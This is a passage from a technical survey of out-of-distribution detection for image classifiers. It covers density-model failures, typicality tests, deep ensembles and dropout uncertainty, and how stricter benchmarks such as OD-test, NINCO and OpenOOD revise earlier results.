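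In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that methods trained on outliers made by perturbing the data, such as background models, fail on certain OOD datasets.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that low density would be a questionable test even if the model were perfect. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when someone records the same data on a different scale. For an invertible function f,

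$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.6 at x = 0.3, so 0.3 looks more anomalous. Recording x² instead makes the density 1 everywhere. Recording x⁴ changes the densities of the same two points to about 0.6 and 5.6, which reverses their order. Neither change loses information, since x can be recovered exactly.

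Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing the coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the inputs by density. Pixel brightness is one of many coordinate systems, and nobody chose it to make anomalies stand out. Their result does not explain why house numbers in particular get high densities in ordinary pixel coordinates, and they acknowledge that it does not apply directly to discrete data.

A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. This is a reason to prefer ratios to plain densities. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also argue that the ratio is a principled method and not a mere fix. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a plain density threshold is a ratio whose denominator, the background distribution, is uniform. In pixel space,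 a uniform background means random noise, which the plain likelihood detects perfectly. To detect house numbers, a ratio needs a background closer to them, so choosing a background amounts to guessing what the OOD inputs will look like.

### Typical images and the most likely image

The most likely image need not resemble anything the model generates. In 1,000 dimensions, a standard Gaussian has its highest density at the origin, but its samples lie about √1000, or 31.6, away from it. The density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times as high as at that distance, but there is so much more space farther out that almost no samples fall near the origin. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set.

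Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers are like the origin in this example. That would explain why a CIFAR-10 model never generates them despite their high likelihood. Their test flags a batch of M images if its average log-likelihood is unusual in either direction:

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right| > \epsilon.$$

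Here $\hat H$ is the average of −log p over the training images. The threshold ε is chosen so that, of many batches drawn from held-out in-distribution images, 99% fall below it.

For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches with two images and all batches with ten, while flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It missed most batches from some other datasets. With PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 printed letters, because their likelihoods almost exactly matched those of the clothes. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even when each had 150 images, because the two datasets contain similar photographs, which have similar likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this result by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two have no classes in common.

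A detector usually has to judge one image at a time. Serrà and colleagues tried a single-image version of the typicality test with Glow. Its AUROC was 84.5% for SVHN but only 45.8% for CelebA. Their comparison of methods also lists the typicality test's AUROC for SVHN as 42%, but that figure is the share of two-image batches flagged. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) start from the same gap between typical and high-density regions but propose a different test.

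### Are the models just wrong?

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) rejects the typicality explanation. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, however many images they drew. House numbers should therefore have zero density under that distribution, and a model that assigns them a high density is inaccurate.

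A density model can rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones even if it misplaces very little probability. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally probable, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones with a true probability of zero. If a model spreads 1% of the probability evenly over the unfamiliar images, each of them gets a probability of one in a million, while each familiar image gets 0.99 in a million. Every unfamiliar image then ranks higher, although 99% of the model's samples are familiar and its average log-likelihood is only 0.01 worse than a perfect model's. With 100 unfamiliar images, misplacing 0.01% of the probability is enough to cause this. Images of house numbers may be such a small group, because far fewer pixel combinations make a smooth image than a textured one.

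*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) also attributes the failure to models that fit the data badly. It gives a one-dimensional example in which the fitted curve peaks at a value that is highly atypical of the data. A single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters, for instance, peaks in the empty space between them.

Zhang and colleagues consider the typical set an arbitrary way to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads. The typical set therefore excludes the all-heads sequence, even though it is the most probable single sequence. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that typicality tests work because the tests compensate for a known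 error in the models, which assign too high a density to some unfamiliar images.

The dispute is over whether house numbers have zero density under the true distribution. Zhang and colleagues concede that the zero-density assumption cannot be tested. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise on the images would make the density positive everywhere. Either way, better density models of the usual kind may not help, because the errors that matter for detection barely change the average likelihood. Zhang and colleagues found that PixelCNN++ could learn to give particular OOD images a low density while keeping the likelihood of ID images high. So the network can learn a better solution than the one ordinary training produces.

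### Ranking outliers below familiar images

Outlier Exposure, which flattens a classifier's predictions on outliers, changes a density model's training in another way. Hendrycks and colleagues add a margin ranking loss that compares an ID image x with an outlier x′. In its usual form, with margin m, this is

$$\max\left(0,\; m - \log p(x) + \log p(x')\right).$$

The loss is zero when the ID image's log-likelihood exceeds the outlier's by at least m. Otherwise, training raises the ID image's log-likelihood and lowers the outlier's. The method needs no labels.

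In a comparison by Serrà and colleagues, a density model trained this way on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 75.8% for SVHN and 68.5% for CIFAR-100. They measured only 8.3% for an ordinary PixelCNN++ on SVHN. A classifier trained with Outlier Exposure reached 98.4% for SVHN and 93.3% for CIFAR-100, but it had the benefit of class labels, which density models do not use.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can generate new images from pure noise. It can also estimate an image's likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects this estimate, as it does in earlier density models. The paper's complexity-corrected likelihood ratio performed about as well as the best detectors based on other generative models.

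Most diffusion-based detectors instead use reconstruction error, as the abnormality module did. They add noise to an image, have the model remove it and measure how much the result differs from the original. *Beyond Penalization* (May 2026) tested the error from a single denoising step on three anomaly benchmarks, which contain tables of measurements rather than photographs. It reports that this error matched or beat older methods, and takes the result as evidence that the error is a reliable general indicator.

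Reconstruction error can be misleading on images. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) note in *DUO* that a diffusion model may reconstruct OOD images as well as familiar ones, or even better. Their detector combines the error with a measure of how sensitive the model's internal features are during denoising. It needs no extra training. Its average AUROC was about six percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing methods, and it achieved the best results so far on near-OOD and high-resolution benchmarks.

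Other recent detectors use more than the finished reconstruction. *EigenScore* (2025) measures how uncertain the model is about the clean image behind a noisy one. This uncertainty is higher for OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes methods that use the process of adding noise instead of reconstruction.

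## Does disagreement among networks reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Density models learn what the inputs look like. Another approach compares the predictions of several classifiers trained for the same task. Training starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order, so two networks of the same design end up with different weights. Even if both label every training image correctly, they can label other images differently.

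Curves through a few points behave the same way. The functions y = x and y = x² both pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1). They differ by 0.25 at x = 0.5 and by 6 at x = 3, and the larger gap is a sign that x = 3 is far from the data. Two functions that extrapolated similarly would not show this gap, even far from the data.

### Switching units off at random

Dropout is a training technique that sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero at each step. It is normally turned off after training, so the complete network makes the predictions. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) instead left it on at test time, ran each input through the network many times and averaged the results. This method is called Monte Carlo dropout. Each pass uses a different random part of the network, so the passes can disagree.

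Gal and Ghahramani's justification was Bayesian. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and it averages the predictions of all plausible weights. Computing this average exactly is infeasible for deep networks. They proved that training with dropout approximates the calculation for a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions.

They illustrated the method by showing a digit classifier 12 images of a 1, rotated in steps. The predicted class changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For the images classified as 5, the softmax probability covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1 across 100 passes, so a single pass could have given a confident answer.

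### Training several networks

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (December 2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell questioned the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. They argued that a true distribution over plausible weights has to depend on the training data, but researchers often fix the dropout rate in advance. They found it more natural to see dropout as averaging many networks that share weights, which suggested averaging separate networks instead.

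Their deep ensemble consists of five networks by default, each with its own random starting weights. Every network trains on the whole dataset in its own random order. Bagging, the classic alternative, trains each network on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and it made the results worse. Training on adversarial examples is optional and helped on some datasets.

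Averaging the networks' probabilities also improves classification. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

### Entropy and mutual information

Let $p^{(m)}$ be the class probabilities from network m, or from pass m with dropout, and let $\bar p$ be their average. The predictive entropy measures how spread out the average is:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} \bar p_i \log \bar p_i.$$

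It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when all classes are equally likely. The mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)}).$$

This equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's prediction and $\bar p$, so it is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities. Both quantities should be higher for unfamiliar inputs, and their negatives serve as detection scores.

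The table shows three pairs of predictions for two classes, using natural logarithms.

| Two networks' predictions | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

Each pair averages to (0.5, 0.5), so the predictive entropy and MSP of the average are the same for every pair. In the top row, the two networks confidently predict different classes, while in the middle row both give the two classes equal probability. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, because more training data could remove it, and the second kind, which comes from ambiguity in the input, aleatoric.

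The bottom row shows a limitation of mutual information. The two networks predict different labels, but both with low confidence, so the mutual information is close to zero.

### Tests on unseen classes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested whether ensembles become less certain about classes missing from training. They used three pairings:

- a network trained on MNIST digits, tested on the printed letters of notMNIST;
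- a network trained on SVHN house numbers, tested on CIFAR-10 photographs;
- a network trained on ImageNet's dogs, tested on its other classes.

In all three, uncertainty about the unseen classes rose with the number of networks. On the letters, the ensemble's predictive entropy rose much faster than that of Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of passes. Many letters still had near-zero entropy under dropout, meaning the averaged prediction was almost certain. On a mixture of digits and letters, dropout's accuracy stayed low even among its most confident answers.

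Predictions had lower entropy on digits than on letters, as detection requires. But the paper shows these results only as histograms and gives no AUROC or FPR95 to compare with the MSP's.

The networks agreed most on the letter I and some forms of J, which look like the digit 1. The training data has no examples from which a network could learn to distinguish an I from a 1, so training more networks is unlikely to produce disagreement. The networks can also agree on inputs far from the training data. Each is a ReLU network whose confidence can grow with distance, so their average prediction stays uncertain there only if they predict different classes.

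### Uncertainty under increasing shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, including Lakshminarayanan, compared the two methods with several others as test images became gradually less like the training data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five levels of intensity. The correct labels stayed the same, so this kind of change is covariate shift.

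They measured calibration as well as accuracy. To compute the expected calibration error, they grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. If a network is 90% confident in its labels for a group of images and 70% of them are correct, the gap is 20 percentage points. The table gives the median and upper quartile of this error over the 80 distorted versions of each test set. Each ensemble had ten networks.

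| Training data | Method | Median error | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Single network, calibrated temperature | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Single network | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet | Single network, calibrated temperature | 7.2% | 12.9% |
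| ImageNet | Monte Carlo dropout | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| ImageNet | Deep ensemble | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Ensembles had the clearest advantage under the distortions that caused the largest errors. Calibrating the temperature on ordinary images worked well for mild distortions but much less well for severe ones. Most of an ensemble's benefit came from the first five networks, though results kept improving slightly up to 50.

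The ranking was different on MNIST, where a method that learns an approximate distribution over the weights did best under heavy shift, but Ovadia and colleagues found this method hard to get working on larger problems. Most methods also gave confident but wrong predictions for notMNIST letters.

Detecting new classes is a different task from staying calibrated on distorted inputs, and the evidence on it was less complete. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were given images of house numbers, temperature scaling, rather than the ensemble, produced the highest entropy. Ensembles did best on the bacterial DNA data used to test likelihood ratios. But the ensemble's accuracy was below 65% even on sequences where it was at least 90% confident, counting every sequence from an unknown class as an error.

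### Is disagreement what helps?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested whether the ensemble's advantage comes from disagreement in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). Their ensembles disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but the individual networks were also less certain about shifted images, and uncertain networks tend to disagree more. When ordinary and shifted images had the same average uncertainty, the networks disagreed almost equally on both.

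They also found that a single larger network could give nearly the same benefit. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network had nearly equal errors on CIFAR-10 and on a newly collected version of its test set. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

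This seems to conflict with an earlier check by Ovadia and colleagues, in which doubling the filters in each layer did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy shift. But the comparisons differ. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, which is still far fewer than in ten networks, while Abe and colleagues chose a larger network to match their ensemble. They acknowledge that such a network is not always easy to find.

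Their shifted datasets contained the same classes as the training data. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) studied new classes instead. Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and averaged the results over nine OOD datasets. They define FPR95 without specifying which class is positive.

| Networks | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
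|---|---|---|---|
| One | MSP | 66.6% | 84.5% |
| One | Entropy | 62.1% | 86.0% |
| One | Energy | 47.7% | 88.6% |
| Five | MSP of the average | 63.5% | 86.7% |
| Five | Predictive entropy | 58.0% | 88.2% |
| Five | Average entropy | 57.5% | 88.1% |
| Five | Mutual information | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Five | Average energy | 43.4% | 90.2% |

Mutual information, the only score in the table that isolates disagreement, did worse than the MSP of a single network. Each network's predictions were already uncertain for most of the OOD images, as in the example of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which left little room for confident disagreement. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a network had misclassified them with high confidence, where mutual information was the best score.

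Xia and Bouganis offer a simpler explanation for why ensembles help. Each network paired with a score is an OOD detector, and averaging cancels some of the mistakes that differ between detectors. If so, the score to average should be the one that works best on a single network. Averaging the energy score gave the best overall result, and even one network with the energy score beat five networks with any of the softmax-based scores. On near-OOD classes, all the gains were small. The ensemble raised the MSP's AUROC from 77.6% to 79.3%, and the average energy reached only 77.6%.

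### Cost, and what happens in large models

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, storage and computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout requires storing only one network, but it still needs a separate forward pass for each sampled dropout mask. For models with billions of weights, even a few copies can be impractical.

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, reduce the storage cost by making the members share most of their weights. They use a standard factorisation that splits each weight matrix of a pretrained model into directions, U and V, and a list of strengths, Σ. The directions stay fixed, and each member learns its own strengths:

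$$W^{(m)} = U\,\Sigma^{(m)}\,V^\top.$$

A matrix with 768 rows and columns has 589,824 weights but only 768 strengths. The whole ensemble typically adds less than 1% to the model's size, and Turkoglu and colleagues report results comparable to those of separate networks. Each member must still process the input, so the method saves much more storage than prediction time.

Ensembles of large networks may also disagree too little. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement shrinks as networks get bigger. The proposed explanation is that a wide network already acts like an average of many smaller ones. If each member averaged 100 independent sub-networks, the spread between members would be a tenth of the spread between sub-networks. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by extracting varied sub-networks from a large model.

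### Recent evidence on disagreement

Mutual information has performed better in recent work than it did in Xia and Bouganis's, but mostly against weaker alternatives. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) compared three measures of disagreement for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mutual information performed best, and the table gives its AUROC.

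| OOD images | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Places365 | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| SVHN | 83.5% | 87.2% |

A measure that counts only disagreement about the predicted label did much worse, scoring 76.2% for the ensemble on CIFAR-100, because it ignores each network's confidence. The comparison did not include predictive entropy. In some other experiments with different networks, the MSP of a single classifier did slightly better on CIFAR-100, so these figures do not show that disagreement is better than the baseline. Hofman and colleagues also warn that the best measure may depend on the kind of shift.

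Separating the two kinds of uncertainty has proved difficult too. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* and found none that measured epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately in practice. Deep ensembles also capture only part of epistemic uncertainty. Their members all learn from the same data, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training but not how predictions would change with a different sample. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that training randomness appears to account for the larger part of epistemic uncertainty.

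Some of the clearest evidence that mutual information helps detect OOD inputs comes from medical records. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained a five-network ensemble on 44 measurements from intensive-care patients and used newborns as the OOD inputs. Mutual information had an AUROC of 75.2%, compared with 70.1% for the MSP, but it still ranked a newborn as more familiar than an intensive-care patient in about a quarter of such pairs. The experiment used only one trained ensemble.

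## Do the early results survive stricter tests?

Most of the results so far come from the teams that proposed the methods, who also chose the networks, the OOD images and often the settings. Starting in 2018, other researchers repeated the comparisons under stricter rules. They found that some early numbers were too high and that many rankings changed depending on the network.

### Tuning on one set of outliers, testing on another

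The teams behind ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector tuned them on images from the same OOD dataset that they used for testing. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how much this practice can flatter a detector. Their procedure, OD-test, uses three datasets:

1. Train the classifier, or whatever model the method needs, on a source dataset.
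2. Use a second dataset as outliers to choose the threshold and any other settings.
3. Measure accuracy on new source images mixed with an equal number of images from a third dataset.

Guessing would therefore be right half the time. The team ran the procedure on all 308 compatible combinations of datasets, which ranged from MNIST digits to the 96-by-96-pixel photographs in STL-10. They also ran the conventional test, which uses the same outlier dataset for tuning and testing, on 46 pairs. The methods included the MSP, ODIN, OpenMax, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, PixelCNN++ and nearest neighbours.

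One method was an ordinary two-class network trained to tell the source images from the tuning outliers. It had learned to separate those two datasets, so it was almost perfect on new images from them, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. In general, the more freely a method could adapt to the tuning outliers, the more the conventional test overstated its accuracy.

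ODIN did best on the larger images, but no method averaged more than about 78% on them. PixelCNN++ was sometimes worse than guessing. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels beat both the MSP and deep ensembles on average because it did well on the small greyscale images, but it was close to chance on the larger ones. The MSP worked better with VGG networks than with ResNets, although the ResNets were the better classifiers.

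These accuracies depend on the threshold as well as the ranking. Suppose every familiar image scores above 0.9 and the tuning outliers are random noise that scores below 0.2. Any threshold between those scores separates the two groups, so the tuned threshold might be 0.5. If unfamiliar photographs then score 0.7, the detector accepts all of them, even though it ranks them below every familiar image and its AUROC is 100%. FPR95 avoids this error because its threshold is set on ID images alone, and AUROC avoids it because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, so OD-test is stricter than either in this respect.

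### Shrunken images

Many of the early CIFAR experiments used LSUN and TinyImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Shrinking a photograph from 256 pixels to 32 on each side replaces every 64 pixels with one. Averaging the 64 gives a smooth picture. Copying one of them, or blending only the nearest few, is quicker but leaves jagged edges and speckles, called aliasing. A detector can then separate the shrunken pictures from CIFAR's by these resizing effects, regardless of what the pictures show.

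This is why Zhang and colleagues left the shrunken images out of their benchmark. The artefacts may also explain why Lee and colleagues often got better scores on LSUN and TinyImageNet from early layers, which respond to texture, than from the final features. It is hard to say how much the artefacts contributed to any published result. Near-perfect detection of these images is weak evidence that a method can recognise new objects.

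### Known objects in the OOD images

The OOD sets for ImageNet had a different fault. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so many everyday photographs contain an object from at least one of them. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each common OOD set and counted those that showed an object from an ImageNet class, leaving out unclear cases.

| OOD set | Images with a known object |
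|---|---|
| Places, a selection of Places365 scenes | 59.5% |
| Species, wildlife photographs | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard, classes close to ImageNet's | 41.6% |
| The 360 classes used to test OpenMax | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O, general photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the labels. For instance, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". In other cases the label doesn't match any ImageNet class but the picture shows one, such as a zebra labeled "striped" in the texture collection.

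This fault makes detectors look worse than they are, especially good ones. One picture shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer confidently recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, so its acceptance of the picture was counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and gave the picture a low score, which was counted as a correct rejection. When the team removed the contaminated images from four popular OOD sets, the Mahalanobis distance improved more than the MSP on all four.

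In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with EVA-02, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. With the best of 21 detectors chosen for each OOD set, cleaning lowered the average FPR95 over 11 sets from 22.6% to 12.2%, and the FPR95 on Species from 40.2% to 15.1%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a clean test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses shown beside it as a reminder of what to look for. On NINCO, many of the 11 detectors they tested did not consistently outperform the MSP.

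Tuning on the test dataset and resizing artefacts inflated the early CIFAR results, especially those of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. Contamination, however, lowered the ImageNet results. For example, some of OpenMax's apparent errors on its 360 unknown classes were probably pictures it was right to accept.

### OpenOOD

Results were also hard to compare because each paper used its own networks and datasets. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, tested old and new methods under the same rules, with separate OOD classes for tuning and testing.

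Under these rules, the performance gap between the older and newer scores was smaller than their original papers suggested, especially on near-OOD images. On the full ImageNet, for instance, ODIN kept its advantage over the MSP only on far-OOD images. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the benchmark's main lesson is that no single detector is best everywhere.

The benchmark's near-OOD figures for ImageNet come from NINCO and SSB-hard, and about 42% of SSB-hard's images contain a known object. A detector that perfectly rejected the other 58% but scored the contaminated images like any other familiar picture would have an AUROC on SSB-hard of 0.58 × 100% + 0.42 × 50%, or about 79%. Scoring higher requires rejecting some pictures that contain known objects, so small differences between methods on SSB-hard are hard to interpret.

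OpenOOD v1.5 also includes a "full-spectrum" test, in which some images of familiar classes show changed conditions, like the truck in fog. A good detector should accept these images and still reject new classes. This will probably be hard for methods such as ODIN, which was better than the MSP at detecting new drawing styles on DomainNet but worse at detecting new objects.

### Counting all of a classifier's failures

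People who use a classifier mostly want to avoid wrong answers, whether the cause is an unfamiliar object or an ordinary mistake. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers should judge all confidence scores by how well they prevent these errors. Their metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), accepts inputs one at a time, from most to least confident. It averages the share of wrong answers among the accepted inputs after each step, so a lower AURC is better.

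Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier labels a dog and a cat correctly, calls a second cat a dog, and then receives an aeroplane, for which any label is wrong. If the detector ranks the images in that order, the error rates among the first one, two, three and four images are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, so the AURC, which is their average, is 0.21. If it ranks the misclassified cat first, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the AURC rises to 0.58. Both rankings have an AUROC of 100% for OOD detection because both put the aeroplane last.

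Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research communities on ordinary test images, mildly shifted images and images of new classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that simple baselines often remained competitive in this comparison. In a related study of medical images, no other score beat the MSP across all sources of failure.

Measurements in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) help explain why the MSP looks better here than in OOD benchmarks. The table summarises AUROCs across 56 ImageNet networks and four kinds of OOD images.

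| Score | Correct ID vs misclassified ID | Correct ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| Gram matrices | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The MSP separates correctly labelled images from OOD images slightly better than the other two scores do. It does worse on misclassified ID images, many of which score as low as OOD images. An OOD benchmark counts rejecting these images as an error, but a user who wants to avoid wrong answers would want them rejected. The Gram-matrix score cannot separate correct labels from incorrect ones at all. This helps it in an OOD benchmark but would hurt it in the test of Jaeger and colleagues.

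### Rankings that depend on the network

The 56 networks in that January 2026 study were all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so they differed mainly in training method. Some learned from blended or cut-up images, some from adversarial examples, and others by comparing images before learning any labels. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each network with eight OOD datasets.

They then split the variation in AUROC into its sources. The kind of OOD image accounted for 34%. The pairing of detector and training recipe accounted for another 21%, far more than either the detector or the recipe alone, meaning that a recipe that helped one detector could harm another. When they left out the near-OOD images, on which all the methods struggled, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

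ReAct, which caps unusually large features, is one of the methods that did worse with newer training recipes. These recipes change how the features are distributed, so a cap designed for the old distribution helps less. Several other recent detectors also did best, or nearly best, on the original network, which researchers most often use to develop them.

The Gram-matrix method of 2019 was much steadier. Its average rank of 6.5 was the second best of the 21 detectors, behind 5.2 for SCALE, a newer method that rescales activations. The MSP ranked low. The mix of test images probably favoured Gram matrices, since only two of the eight datasets were near-OOD, where Sastry and Oore had found their method weak. The others included handwritten digits, clothing and synthetic patterns, which all differ from ImageNet photographs in texture.

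The study also found limits to Vaze and colleagues' advice, based on their open-set results, to train a better classifier. Average detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) only up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original training recipe. Among more accurate networks, it fell slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08). Techniques such as blending images improve classification but compress the features and bring the largest logits closer together, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

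In a study first released in November 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also varied the type of network. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on vision transformers pretrained on other data. Each network learned to classify images from CIFAR-10, one of two versions of CIFAR-100, or TinyImageNet. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space. The following scores ranked highest most often.

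| What the detector must reject | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID images | MSP and similar scores | MSP and similar scores |
| Near-OOD images | MaxLogit, energy | No consistent winner |
| Mid-OOD images | Energy, distance to class means or boundaries | Reconstruction error of the features |
| Far-OOD images | Distance to class means or boundaries | ViM and other residual scores |

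Shrunken LSUN pictures were among the OOD images, so resizing artefacts may have affected some of these results.

The team connects the differences to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network's features to cluster around their class means and of its class weights to align with those means. Collapse was strong in the VGG networks and weak in the transformers. Scores based on class means suit strongly collapsed networks because the means describe the classes well.

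If so, measuring the features should show which detectors will work, without any OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model on the VGG networks to predict a shortlist of good detectors from eight such measurements, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks. They judged each shortlist by the gap between its best detector and the best one available. For far-OOD images, the average gap was 0.50 on their error scale, compared with 2.57 for the best single detector used everywhere. But the shortlists had about eight detectors, and a random shortlist of the same size had a gap of only 1.43. Much of the gain therefore came from having eight attempts instead of one, and a user would still have to choose one detector from the list. On 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlists did no better than random ones.

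### The invisible gorilla effect

Detection can also depend on which part of an image the classifier has learned to use. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (February 2026), Anthony, Liang and colleagues tested 40 methods on seven benchmarks. The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

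One of their classifiers labelled skin lesions as benign or malignant. The team trained it on photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested whether the detectors flagged photographs that contained them. Most methods detected red artefacts, which resemble a lesion, better than black or green ones. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The effect remained when the team recoloured the charts in the same photographs, so other differences between the pictures did not cause it.

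A second experiment used chest X-rays, in which the heart looks bright. With a network trained to recognise enlarged hearts, the team could detect small bright squares more easily than dark ones. After they darkened the hearts and trained new networks, dark squares were easier to detect. An OOD input that looks more like the training data therefore isn't always harder to detect, although the usual distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD assumes it is.

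On the real skin photographs, methods based on hidden features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the artefact's colour did not match the lesion. Methods based on the output or the last hidden layer lost only 1.5 points, but their scores were lower to begin with. None of them exceeded 77% on the colour charts, while seven of the 17 feature-based methods exceeded 90% even for the harder colours. Anthony and colleagues tested 3,795 settings in total and reported the best one for each method, so these figures are optimistic.

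They argue that the drop is larger because the network's features already vary a lot with colour, so the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to an unusual colour. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to artefact colour narrowed the gap for several methods.

An ink mark does not change the diagnosis, so these are cases of covariate shift. They still matter, because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink.

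### Which early methods are still competitive?

The MSP remains a strong choice for catching a classifier's mistakes, and Gram matrices still work well across training recipes. ODIN no longer beats the MSP consistently. The Mahalanobis distance is still among the best methods on ImageNet, but mostly in its corrected versions, as the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* benchmark of September 2026 shows.

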